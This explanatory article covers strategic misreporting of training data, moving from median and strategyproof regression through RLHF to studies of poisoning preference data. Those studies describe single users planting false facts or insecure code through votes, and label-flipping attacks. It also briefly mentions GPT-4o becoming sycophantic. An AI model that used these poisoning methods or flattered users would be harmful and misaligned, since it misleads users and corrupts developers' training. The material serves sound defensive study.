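# Training data contributors who misreport in order to steer a shared model

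## What does it mean to steer a shared model by misreporting data?

Strategic misreporting happens when someone gives a learning system data that differs from what they believe or prefer, in order to pull the resulting model towards their own wishes. It is possible wherever several people or organisations (the contributors) supply labels, comparisons or records, a fixed procedure (the learner) fits one model to all their reports, and everybody has to live with that model. Economists studied the same problem in elections and auctions for decades before computer scientists took it up in machine learning.

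*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) describes a search company that pays people to score how well web pages answer queries. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines put the carmaker first. An animal lover on the panel may score the carmaker's site far lower than she thinks it deserves, hoping to lift pages about the big cat, and a car enthusiast may inflate the site's score to counter her. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) imagines managers who sort a thousand all-staff emails into "work-related" and "spam" to train a company filter. The head of research thinks roughly 90% of the sales department's messages are worthless, so he marks them all as spam. The head of sales suspects this and marks none of them. Store managers at the fashion chain Zara, whose stock requests feed a demand forecast,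 face a similar temptation to misreport.

Ordinary learning theory does not protect against misreporting, because a learner can fit false labels very well. The theory's guarantees concern how well a model fitted to a sample will do on new data from the same source, and they assume the labels are honest.

### Five people and one number

The simplest useful case is a model with just one number, such as the score one answer should get. Suppose five people believe the score should be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, respectively, and each wants the model's number to be as close as possible to their own.

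Suppose first that the learner takes the mean, which is 5. Of all numbers, this one has the smallest total squared error against the five true values: 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 36 = 50. The person at 11 is unhappy with it. If she reports 41 instead, the reports sum to 55 and the model moves to 11, where she wants it. She doesn't need to know what the others reported. The published mean was 6 below the value she wanted, and with five contributors she has to exaggerate by 5 to move it by 1, so she adds 30. The squared error against the true values is now 230. Dekel and colleagues give a smaller example with two people, at 2 and 0, in which the first reports 4 and moves the mean from 1 to 2.

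The others can retaliate. The person at 2 could report −43 and bring the mean back down to 2, and with no limit on reports this never settles. If reports must lie between 0 and 50, the four lower people all report 0, the person at 11 reports 50, and the mean settles at 10, where nobody can move it closer to their own opinion by changing only their own report. The squared error there is 175. The data are also useless for any other purpose, since four people with different opinions all reported 0.

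Now suppose the learner takes the median, the middle report, which is 4. If the person at 11 reports 41, the median stays at 4, because she was already above it. She can move it only by reporting something below 4, which moves it away from her. The same is true of the person at 5. The people at 2 and 3 can move the median only by reporting something above 4, which moves it away from them too. The person at 4 already has what he wants.

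The median's squared error is 55, against 50 for the mean. Getting honest reports therefore adds 10% to the error here, which is small next to 230. The increase is partly a result of squaring the distances. If we add up the distances without squaring them, the median scores 11 and the mean 12, so the median fits best and honesty requires no loss of accuracy. The same is true of some forms of regression with absolute loss.

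### The vocabulary, on the same example

A learner is *strategyproof* if no contributor can do better than report truthfully, whatever the others report. Write $t_i$ for contributor $i$'s true data, $s_i$ for any other report, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, $f$ for the learner and $u_i$ for how much $i$ likes the resulting model. The condition is

$$u_i\big(f(t_i, s_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(s_i, s_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for all } i,\ t_i,\ s_i,\ s_{-i}.$$

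The median is strategyproof, unlike the mean. Strategyproofness must hold whatever the others report, so a contributor can be honest without guessing whether anyone else is.

*Group strategyproofness* is a stronger condition, under which no coalition can misreport so that some members gain and none loses. The median also satisfies it. To raise the median above 4, a coalition needs someone whose true value is 4 or less to report a value above 4, and that person ends up worse off. The same argument applies to lowering it.

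A learner is *ε-strategyproof* if a contributor can gain at most ε by misreporting. On the scale from 0 to 50, one of $n$ contributors can shift the mean by at most $50/n$, so ε is 10 for five people and 0.01 for 5,000. However, this bound covers only one person misreporting at a time. If a thousand people hold each of the five original values and they all exaggerate, the mean still settles at 10.

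*Social welfare* is the sum or average of what all contributors get from the model. If each person's loss is their squared distance from the model's number, welfare is −50 under the mean of honest reports and −55 under the median.

The *approximation ratio* compares a learner's result with the best fit to the true data, in the worst case. On our five values the median's ratio is 55/50, or 1.1, but it can be higher on other values. With three people at 0 and two at 10, the median is 0 and its squared error is 200, while the mean is 4 with an error of 120. That gives 5/3, the highest possible ratio for five people, and the worst case rises towards 2 for larger odd groups. The *price of strategyproofness* is the best approximation ratio that any strategyproof learner can reach. In some papers, a smaller ratio is worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening,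 Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ratio as the welfare achieved divided by the best possible welfare, so it never exceeds 1.

### Two results from voting theory

The median is one of a family of strategyproof rules that Hervé Moulin described in 1980 for people with *single-peaked* preferences. Each person has one ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it in either direction. Moulin considered rules that use only the reported ideal points, treat everyone alike and never choose an outcome when everybody would prefer another. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, up to one fewer than the number of people, and takes the median of them all. These fixed ballots are usually called phantom voters, as in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* by Jennings, Laraki and colleagues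 (2021).

With five people, there are four phantoms to place. Two at each far end cancel out and leave the plain median. All four at the bottom give the minimum, which is 2. Phantoms at 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the median of 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 11, 20, 30 and 40, which is 10. The mean also settled at 10 when everyone exaggerated on a scale from 0 to 50, but now all five people tell the truth. The *revelation principle* in game theory generalizes this. It says that if the rule builds in the contributors' best lies, they no longer need to lie.

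Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) show in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* that a few more rules are strategy-proof if people dislike a miss above their ideal point exactly as much as an equal miss below it, as they do under squared error. These additional rules are medians with jumps in them, so the basic picture still holds.

The median's protection against lying depends on single-peaked preferences, though. Suppose the person at 11 would take 3 as her second choice and finds 4 the worst. If she reports 3, the median drops from 4 to 3, and she gains by lying. Such preferences aren't unusual. Someone may want a chatbot to either answer a risky medical question in full or refuse outright, and think a vague, partial answer is worse than both.

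The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from three or more options, without using chance, when voters may rank the options in any order. As Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, every such rule has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter always gets their favourite, some option can never win, or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting.

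Their example has three voters and three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, which can be read as candidate versions of a model. The version with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. One voter backs *a*, another backs *b*, and the third prefers *c*, then *b*, then *a*. If the third voter votes honestly, the options tie and *a*, her least favourite, wins. If she votes for *b* instead, *b* wins. More elaborate ballots don't prevent this, because Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general one that covers games of any form. It shows that, outside trivial cases, no game guarantees every player, whatever their preferences, a move that is best regardless of what the others do. Training a neural network to act as the voting rule doesn't eliminate the problem either, as An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable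 Social Choice*. Training can make successful manipulation rarer, but a deterministic rule with three or more reachable outcomes and no dictator remains open to it.

Choosing at random partly solves the problem. A *random dictatorship* picks one contributor by a fixed lottery and does what that contributor wants. Nobody can affect the lottery, and whoever wins it does best by having told the truth, so the rule is *strategyproof in expectation*, meaning that no misreport improves a contributor's average outcome. If our five people have equal chances, the expected squared error is 100, which is more than the median's and twice the mean's. With equal chances, it is always twice the mean's, whatever values people hold, unless they all agree. Gibbard later showed that randomisation allows few other strategyproof rules. With unrestricted preferences, every strategyproof randomised rule is a lottery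 over rules in which at most one vote counts or at most two options can win.

So one has to give something up. One can restrict the preferences people may have, accept a worse fit, tolerate a small gain ε from lying, or use payments. Conitzer and Walsh also consider whether a useful lie might be too hard to compute, but for many common voting rules a simple, fast algorithm finds one.

### Carelessness, sabotage and gaming one's own features

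Bad data have other causes, and the remedies differ.

A careless contributor misreports without aiming for any particular result. If the person at 11 types 1 by mistake, the mean drops to 3, which is bad for her too. Such mistakes go in all directions, so they tend to cancel out as the number of contributors grows, and asking several people the same question catches many of them. A steering contributor's errors all go in the same direction, so more data from that contributor makes the model worse.

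Strategyproofness doesn't protect against a saboteur who wants to break the model, since it makes honesty the best choice only for people who want a model that suits them. A *Byzantine-robust* learner does help, because its result stays bounded when a minority of contributors send arbitrary data. The two properties are easy to confuse because the median has both. Whatever the fifth person sends, the median of her report with 2, 3, 4 and 5 stays between 3 and 4. Random dictatorship is strategyproof but not Byzantine-robust, since a saboteur who reports a million gets a million one time in five. A rule that drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest gives 4 on our values, and a lone saboteur in the fifth seat can't push it outside the range from 3 to 4. But this rule isn't strategyproof, because the person at 5 can report 8, so that the rule averages 3, 4 and 8, and get exactly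 5.

Dekel and colleagues say that earlier work designed algorithms to tolerate noise, whereas theirs tries to remove the reason for adding it. The research on corrupted preference data that Kleine Buening and colleagues review assumes that an adversary controls some fraction of the samples. In the strategic setting, every contributor may be misreporting, but only as far as it benefits them.

People who alter their own features to get a better decision from a finished model aren't trying to change the model. For example, a loan applicant might pay down one credit card the week before applying. Researchers study this behaviour as *strategic classification*, and the defence is to rely on features that are hard to fake.

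Honest contributors with extreme views are the easiest group to treat unfairly. The person at 11, for example, sincerely holds 11. An extreme report doesn't prove that someone misreported, and a learner that discards outliers will discard the views of honest minorities along with the false reports.

### How preference training works

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people preferred in comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard approach to aligning frontier AI models. RLHF is now one of several methods used after a language model's initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and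 describes its role as training style and preferences that are hard to quantify. This is the part of training exposed to steering by misreported data, because there is no answer key to check the labels against.

The process starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People, here called *labelers*, see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is a request for help replying to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer is an apology with a proposed new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

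The next step turns choices into scores, by way of the *Bradley–Terry model*. If answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has score $r(x,y)$, the probability that a labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Zermelo documented the formula in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to produce these scores, usually by adapting the language model itself. They adjust the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

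Then the language model, which in this role has the name *policy*, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective includes a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales, so a small β magnifies small differences in score. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but learn from the same comparisons, so labelers have the same opportunity to steer the model by misreporting.

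Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeler has a private reward function and wants a policy that scores well on it. They define misreporting as making choices as though one had a different reward function. An honest labeler's choices still vary, in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry formula gives, so somebody who picks an answer 65% of the time isn't lying when she picks the other one.

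Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, the starting model gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. Five labelers judge the pair equally often and many times over. Four lean slightly to B and pick A 45% of the time, while the fifth leans to A and picks it 65% of the time. If all five are honest, A wins 49% of the pooled comparisons, the fitted score gap is −0.04, and the trained model gives A about 40% of the time. If the fifth labeler instead picks A every time, A wins 56% of the comparisons, the gap rises to 0.24, and the model gives A about 92% of the time. She is better off, but by less than the other four together are worse off, because her true score gap in favour of A is 0.62 and their gaps in favour of B add up to 0.80. The other four can respond by always choosing B. The model then almost never gives A, and the dataset records absolute preferences for all five labelers, though their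 true preferences are weak.

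## Do contributors misreport in practice, and how far can they move a model?

Some studies examine how often people misreport, and others measure how much misreports can change a model. Players in a laboratory game and managers of clothes shops decided what to report, so their behaviour shows whether people misreport when they stand to gain. In experiments on language models, the researchers supply the false data themselves, so they can measure how far it moves a model but not whether anyone would make the effort to supply it outside a laboratory.

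### A laboratory game with money at stake

In theory, people should exaggerate when the learner takes a mean and tell the truth when it takes a median, but real people may not work this out. In *Strategic behavior in regressions*, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) tested whether they do, using 96 undergraduates at the University of Valencia.

The game resembled a tax declaration. Each group had eight players, whose incomes were the even numbers from 2 to 16. A player's true contribution was her income plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, and only she saw it. Each player reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and a computer fitted a straight line to the reports, with income on the horizontal axis. She earned 5 points minus the distance between her true contribution and the line's height at her income, with a minimum of zero, so she wanted the line to pass close to her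 true contribution. Each group played 48 rounds.

For six of the twelve groups, the computer used *ordinary least squares*, which extends the mean to straight lines by picking the line with the smallest total squared error. The instructions included an example of a player with an income of 16 and a true contribution of 10. If everyone is honest, the line's value at her income is 14.3 and she earns 0.7 points. If she reports 2.3 instead, that value drops to 11.1 and she earns 3.9 points.

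How far a player can move the line at her own income depends on where she sits. For each unit she adds to her report, the line moves by her *leverage*,

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is her income and $\bar x$ is the average income, here 9. This comes to 1/8 + 49/168, or 0.42, at incomes of 2 and 16. At incomes of 8 and 10 it is only 1/8 + 1/168, or 0.13. The player in the example lowered her report by 7.7 and moved the line by 3.2. With an income of 10, the same lie would have moved it by 1.0.

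The other six groups played under the *resistant line*, a strategyproof rule built from medians. It uses only the reports from the three players with the lowest incomes and the three with the highest. The computer draws a line from each low-income report to each high-income report, finds the median slope for each low-income player, and then takes the median of those three slopes. The final line runs through two of the reports. As with the median, a player whose true contribution lies off the line can only push the line further from it by misreporting.

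Under least squares, reports differed from the truth by 2.79 on average, compared with 1.32 under the resistant line. The gap appeared in every period of the game and at every income. Misreports under least squares started at about 3.5 and fell to between 2.5 and 3 over the game, so experience reduced them only a little. The journal version of the study, by Perote, Perote-Pena and Vorsatz (2015), also reports more misreporting under least squares.

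Players misreported by an average of 1.32 under that rule, even though none of them could gain by it. The rule ignores reports from the players with incomes of 8 and 10, so they couldn't affect the line at all. They still misreported by 1.42 and 1.26 on average, about as much as everyone else. Confusion, experimenting or indifference probably explains most of this. If so, the incentive to steer accounts for about half of the misreporting under least squares, and the rest would have happened anyway.

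Players also steered the line less skilfully than they could have in theory. To raise the line by one unit at her own income, a player with an income of 8 or 10 has to add 7.6 to her report. Under least squares, players at those incomes misreported by an average of 2.80 and 2.53 respectively, which moves the line by about a third of a unit. Players with an income of 16 misreported most, by 4.23 on average. Perote and colleagues suggest that these players may have expected others to distort the line.

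If so, they were right. The true relationship has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The least-squares lines had an average intercept of 1.45 and an average slope of 0.80, so their predictions were about 1.7 too low at an income of 16. The resistant lines had an average intercept of −0.10 and an average slope of 0.96, which are statistically indistinguishable from the true values.

Misreporting also cost the players money. They earned 2.91 points a round under least squares and 3.26 under the resistant line. Given the size of the random amounts, they would have earned about 3.6 under least squares with honest reports, so misreporting turned least squares from the better rule into the worse one.

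However, the players were unusually well informed. The least-squares instructions included two examples of profitable lies, and after every round players saw the fitted line next to their own true value. Someone who labels data for a company gets neither, so I expect ordinary contributors to steer less skilfully, though not necessarily less often.

### What happened at Zara

Zara is the best-known case outside the laboratory, though the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Caro and Gallien (2007), in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network*, worked with the company on how to divide limited stock among more than a thousand shops. Each week, store managers received a list of available items, without the total quantity in the warehouse, and sent back the quantities they wanted. A warehouse team then adjusted the requests to fit the stock, usually by reducing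 them.

Zara rewarded managers mainly for sales in their own shops. A manager who needs ten coats and expects the warehouse to halve every request will ask for twenty. Caro and Gallien write that they "believe" managers frequently asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected a popular item would run short, but they don't measure how often or by how much.

Later papers state the claim with more confidence. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) refers to "ample evidence" that many managers manipulated their requests, and Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that managers frequently inflated them. But in SupplyChainBrain's *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'*, Zara's chief financial officer, Miguel Diaz, described the requests as each manager's unscientific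 view of what would sell, with no limit on quantities. An optimistic manager would order too much, just as a strategic one would, so the requests alone would not show which managers were misreporting.

Under the old system, the warehouse team read these requests, and no model was involved. Caro and Gallien proposed a new system that forecasts demand from past sales and some input from store managers, and then calculates the shipments. A manager can't exaggerate past sales as easily as a request, so this should leave less room for steering. In a field experiment, the new system appeared to increase sales. But it also replaced an overworked team with an optimisation program, so we can't infer from the gain how much damage the inflated requests had done.

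I think Zara is still a useful case. The managers had a clear motive to misreport, the people who studied the system up close thought they did, and Zara had no way to check what a shop truly needed. But the case doesn't give us a rate of misreporting that we could apply to other settings.

### Ratings that change from one day to the next

In the Valencia experiment, the researchers knew every player's true value. In preference data, a lie is hard to tell apart from an unusual taste or a moment of inattention, because nobody knows what the labeler truly prefers. Researchers can still check whether the same person gives the same answer twice.

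Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, checked how consistently people scored similar items in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains people's judgments of how harmful a prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%).

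One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, both asking for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one the maximum harm score and the other zero. Among prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

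In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical answer at least 15 points differently, and they sorted these by likely cause:

- In 25 cases, they thought the person had no real opinion, as with the greeting.
- In 14, the person seemed to form an opinion on the spot. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
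- In four, the person had apparently misunderstood the task or not read carefully.
- In one, the person seemed to have a real view that hadn't settled yet.

The researchers sorted these 44 cases using their own judgment and chose them because the scores disagreed, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. Still, none of the examples seems strategic. For example, a person who wants a stricter model gains nothing by scoring the same dangerous request 100 and then 0.

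Such instability doesn't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They read this as a bias towards permissive judgments. But part of it may come from the scale, because someone who answers at random will average about 50, which looks permissive wherever careful raters average more.

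So a dataset can contain a lot of disagreement, even disagreement that leans in one direction, without anybody trying to steer the model. If a group of raters pulls the harm scores down, that isn't enough to show that they're running a campaign. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

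Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test for strategic behaviour, and their method would miss it, because a rater who wants a permissive model and scores every borderline prompt 0 is perfectly consistent. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters would keep her scores and remove many of the honest but wavering raters who dilute them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such filtering improves the final reward model.

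### One user with prompts and votes

Like paid labelers, chatbot users shape models. Most chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies use some of these votes in training. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI used answers that users had flagged as non-factual to help train reward models, which made GPT-4 invent fewer facts than its predecessor.

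Feedback can also move a model in a direction that nobody planned, without users coordinating. In April 2025, OpenAI published an account of how GPT-4o had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, and researchers now cite sycophancy as a known risk of learning from user feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, think the interface makes coordination less likely because it encourages quick individual votes and gives groups no way to discuss or submit feedback together.

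Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied how one ordinary user could deliberately influence a model. The user can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't edit an answer, add text to the training data or see how training works. They simulated the user's votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on the mixture. Their main training method, KTO, learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes without needing comparisons between answers.

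The user tried to make the model treat an invented animal (the "wag") as real, repeat false financial news, or write code with a known security flaw. Hillel and colleagues tested the trained model with *forced-choice* questions, where it had to pick between a correct and a false option, and *open-ended* questions, where it wrote its own answer.

| Goal | Test | User's examples in the training data | False or insecure answers |
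|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | Forced choice | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary ones | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented animal and false news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | No lasting effect |
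| False facts, preliminary test | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

Most chatbot users ask open questions, so the forced-choice figures don't reflect typical use. On open questions, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge even when 40% of the training examples came from the hostile user. It took 5,000 examples, half of the dataset, to get false answers 16% of the time. I don't think this is a realistic threat from one person with a thumbs-up button.

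The code result worries me more. With only 200 examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to strengthen a habit a model already has than to teach it a new fact. Most people who would want to steer a chatbot want it to be a bit blunter, refuse less often or lean towards their side of an argument, rather than to learn about imaginary animals. The model already shows each of those habits some of the time.

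A company might also fail to notice the manipulation, because a routine check of the model's abilities would have found nothing wrong. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments.

Hillel and colleagues also gave an attacker direct access to the training data and kept the proportion of false examples at 10%. The model then chose the false option in 97% of forced-choice tests and gave false answers to 93% of open-ended questions. Limiting the attacker to prompting and voting therefore removed almost all of their power to teach the model false facts, as measured by the test that matters most.

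The training method also matters. With direct preference optimisation instead, the reported effect was 11% in forced-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. The paper calls this comparable to its main results, which seems to overstate the similarity.

### When honest data dilute a misreport

Hillel and colleagues argue that, contrary to a common assumption, one person's votes can affect a model even among millions of others. In their false-news experiment, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of bad examples, and adding ordinary ones did little to reduce it. They cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that the number of harmful documents in a training corpus mattered more than their share.

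They attribute this to the bad examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other topics and pushes it in unrelated directions. This fits the simple model of preference training from earlier, in which one labeler in five raised her favourite answer, A, from 40% to 92% by always choosing it over B. Suppose she instead judges the pair along with 99 others, who each pick A 45% of the time. The same lie now raises A from 13% to 14%. But if those 99 people judge other prompts, and nothing the model learns there carries over, her labels are the only evidence on that question, even though she is just 1% of the labelers.

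Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can see a whole preference dataset, can reverse any of its labels, and wants to produce one particular model. Their analysis is theoretical and covers direct preference optimisation for models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features.

Their argument goes as follows. Training stops where the honest comparisons no longer pull the model in any direction. At the attacker's target, they do still pull it away, with some total force $g^\dagger$. Each flipped label changes this force by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in, and the size of that change is at most $2\beta$, where β again sets the penalty on drift. To hold the model at the target, the flips have to cancel the whole force, so

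$$\text{number of flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

The force is a sum over all comparisons, so if a developer collects twice as many honest comparisons of the same kind, the force and the minimum number of flips both roughly double. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new comparisons without changing existing ones. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of that paper, the number of false comparisons this attacker needs also grows in proportion to the honest dataset.

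I think both results on dilution are right, and they differ because of what the attacker wants to change. Only comparisons that bear on that change resist it. If the target differs from the honest model on a topic that the honest data never touch, adding honest data on other topics doesn't help, and $g^\dagger$ in the formula stays small however large the dataset becomes. But if the attacker wants to overturn what thousands of people have said about a topic, the resistance grows with each of those people.

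So it matters who chooses the questions. A paid labeler can only reverse labels on questions the developer gives her, and the developer can give the same questions to several people. A chatbot user can pick a topic that nobody else is asking about. I therefore expect steering through user feedback to work best on obscure matters, such as a small company's reputation, and worst on the controversies that most people worry about, where users on the other side are voting too.

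Labelers can steer a model with fewer flipped labels than simple counting suggests. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) model a malicious labeler who can change only the labels, not the prompts or the answers. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 adjustable features and learns from 100,000 comparisons. The labels then affect the result only through 1,000 weighted sums, so many label patterns produce exactly the same reward model. An attacker can look for the pattern that needs the fewest flips. In their experiments, this reduced the number of flips significantly, particularly when there were few features relative to the amount of data.

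For a developer, this means that the share of untrusted labels understates the risk. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker can see and change all the labels, while a real labeler sees only her own batch. Yang and colleagues also show that finding out whether any set of flips reaches a given target is computationally hard in general. They have faster methods that work under certain conditions. On a public dataset of human preferences, the success of these methods depended heavily on how similar the comparisons were to one another.

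Models also differ a lot in how easily bad data move them, as was already clear from older systems. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset so that models would mention a certain brand, politician or political topic whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. Across 21 models, the average rise in such mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 80, and larger models weren't reliably safer. The attacker in this study could rewrite both prompts and answers, far more than a labeler can do.

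### Attackers without costs, and filters without documentation

In all these experiments on models, the attacker has a fixed goal and pursues it without effort or risk. Real contributors have limited time and may lose a job or an account if caught. Many care only mildly about how the model behaves. The students in Valencia had money at stake and a worked example of how to cheat, and they still moved the line much less than they could have. A study that simulates 200 hostile votes shows what those votes would do, but not whether real contributors would care enough to cast them.

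The experiments also use a fixed dataset for the other contributors, so nobody notices the change and votes against it. In the strategic setting, contributors respond to each other, so opposing exaggerations may partly cancel out, as in the example with five people and one number. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that even a single strategic labeler can badly distort the outcome of RLHF, but we can't infer from a worst-case proof how often anything like this happens.

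A commercial chatbot's exposure also depends on how the company filters feedback before training on it. Hillel and colleagues used open models, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. Limiting how many votes one account can contribute on a topic would probably stop the user they describe, unless that user opened more accounts. A company that trains on every vote it receives would be much more exposed. AI companies don't disclose how they filter user feedback, so outsiders can't tell how exposed a given chatbot is. Hillel and colleagues contacted the major providers about the weakness to help them fix it.

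## Which regression rules make honest labels the best choice, and how much accuracy do they lose?

The median stops people from exaggerating when the model is a single number, but most models make different predictions for different inputs. In linear regression, contributor $i$ has a true label $y_i$ at a point $x_i$, and the learner fits a line to everyone's reported labels, or a plane if there are several features. The theory starts with a simple case in which the points are public, so people can lie only about their labels, and each person wants the prediction at her own point to be as close as possible to her true label.

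Dekel and colleagues give the example of a firm that divides computing jobs among outside providers and has to estimate each provider's capacity. Each provider wants the estimate of its own capacity to be accurate, because too few jobs cost it revenue and too many overload it.

### Why least squares rewards exaggeration

Four contributors at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ have true labels 0, 1, 2 and 7. If they report honestly, least squares fits the line $y = 2.2x - 0.8$, which predicts −0.8, 1.4, 3.6 and 5.8, with a total squared error of 4.8. The person at $x = 3$ wants a prediction of 7 but gets 5.8. Her leverage (how far the line moves at her point for each unit she adds to her report) is 0.7, so she can get 7 by reporting about 8.7. The total squared error against the true labels then rises to 6.9. The prediction for the person at $x = 2$, whose true label is 2, rises from 3.6 to 4.3.

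In least squares, each label in effect pulls the line towards itself with a force proportional to its distance from the line, so a more extreme report pulls harder. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, prove that contributors can also gain by misreporting under every rule that minimises the sum of errors raised to some power above 1, with or without a smooth convex penalty on large coefficients. Under these rules, raising a contributor's report always raises the prediction at her own point, so she can gain by shifting her report a little whenever the line misses her true label. Dekel and colleagues prove a similar result for any convex loss whose slope grows without limit, unless the model is flexible enough to fit every label exactly.

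### Why absolute error doesn't

If the learner minimises the sum of absolute errors instead, a label's effect on the line depends on which side of the line it lies, not on how far away it is. With our four contributors, several lines tie for the smallest total. A common tie-break is to take the line with the smallest coefficients, here $y = x$, which misses the person at $x = 3$ by 4. Reporting 70 would leave the line where it is, and reporting 2 would lower it to 2 at her point, further from what she wants.

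This doesn't yet rule out a clever lie by a coalition. Dekel and colleagues prove that no such lie exists, so the rule is group strategyproof. Suppose that some people misreport, the line changes from $f$ to $g$, and none of the misreporters ends up worse off. Their argument shows that $f$ and $g$ must then be the same line:

1. Start at $f$ and take a small step towards $g$. At each misreporter's point, the prediction either stays put or moves towards her true label, since otherwise $g$ would leave her worse off.
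2. Replace each false label by $g$'s prediction at that point. The learner still picks $g$, because this change helps $g$ at least as much as it helps any other line. Now the small step also moves the prediction towards the false label, by the same distance as towards the true one.
3. Everyone else's labels are the same in both datasets, whether honest or not. So the step changes the total absolute error by the same amount on the true data as on the false data.
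4. On the true data, $f$ was the best fit, so the step can't reduce the total there, and therefore can't reduce it on the false data either. The total is a convex function, meaning that if the first step towards $g$ doesn't help, going all the way doesn't help. So $g$ fits the false data no better than $f$ does.
5. The two lines therefore tie on the false data, and the fixed tie-break picks $f$ both times.

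The third step fails for squared error. Moving the line one unit closer to a label reduces the squared error by 19 if the label is 10 units away, but by only 3 if it is 2 units away, so a false label further from the line changes which line fits best.

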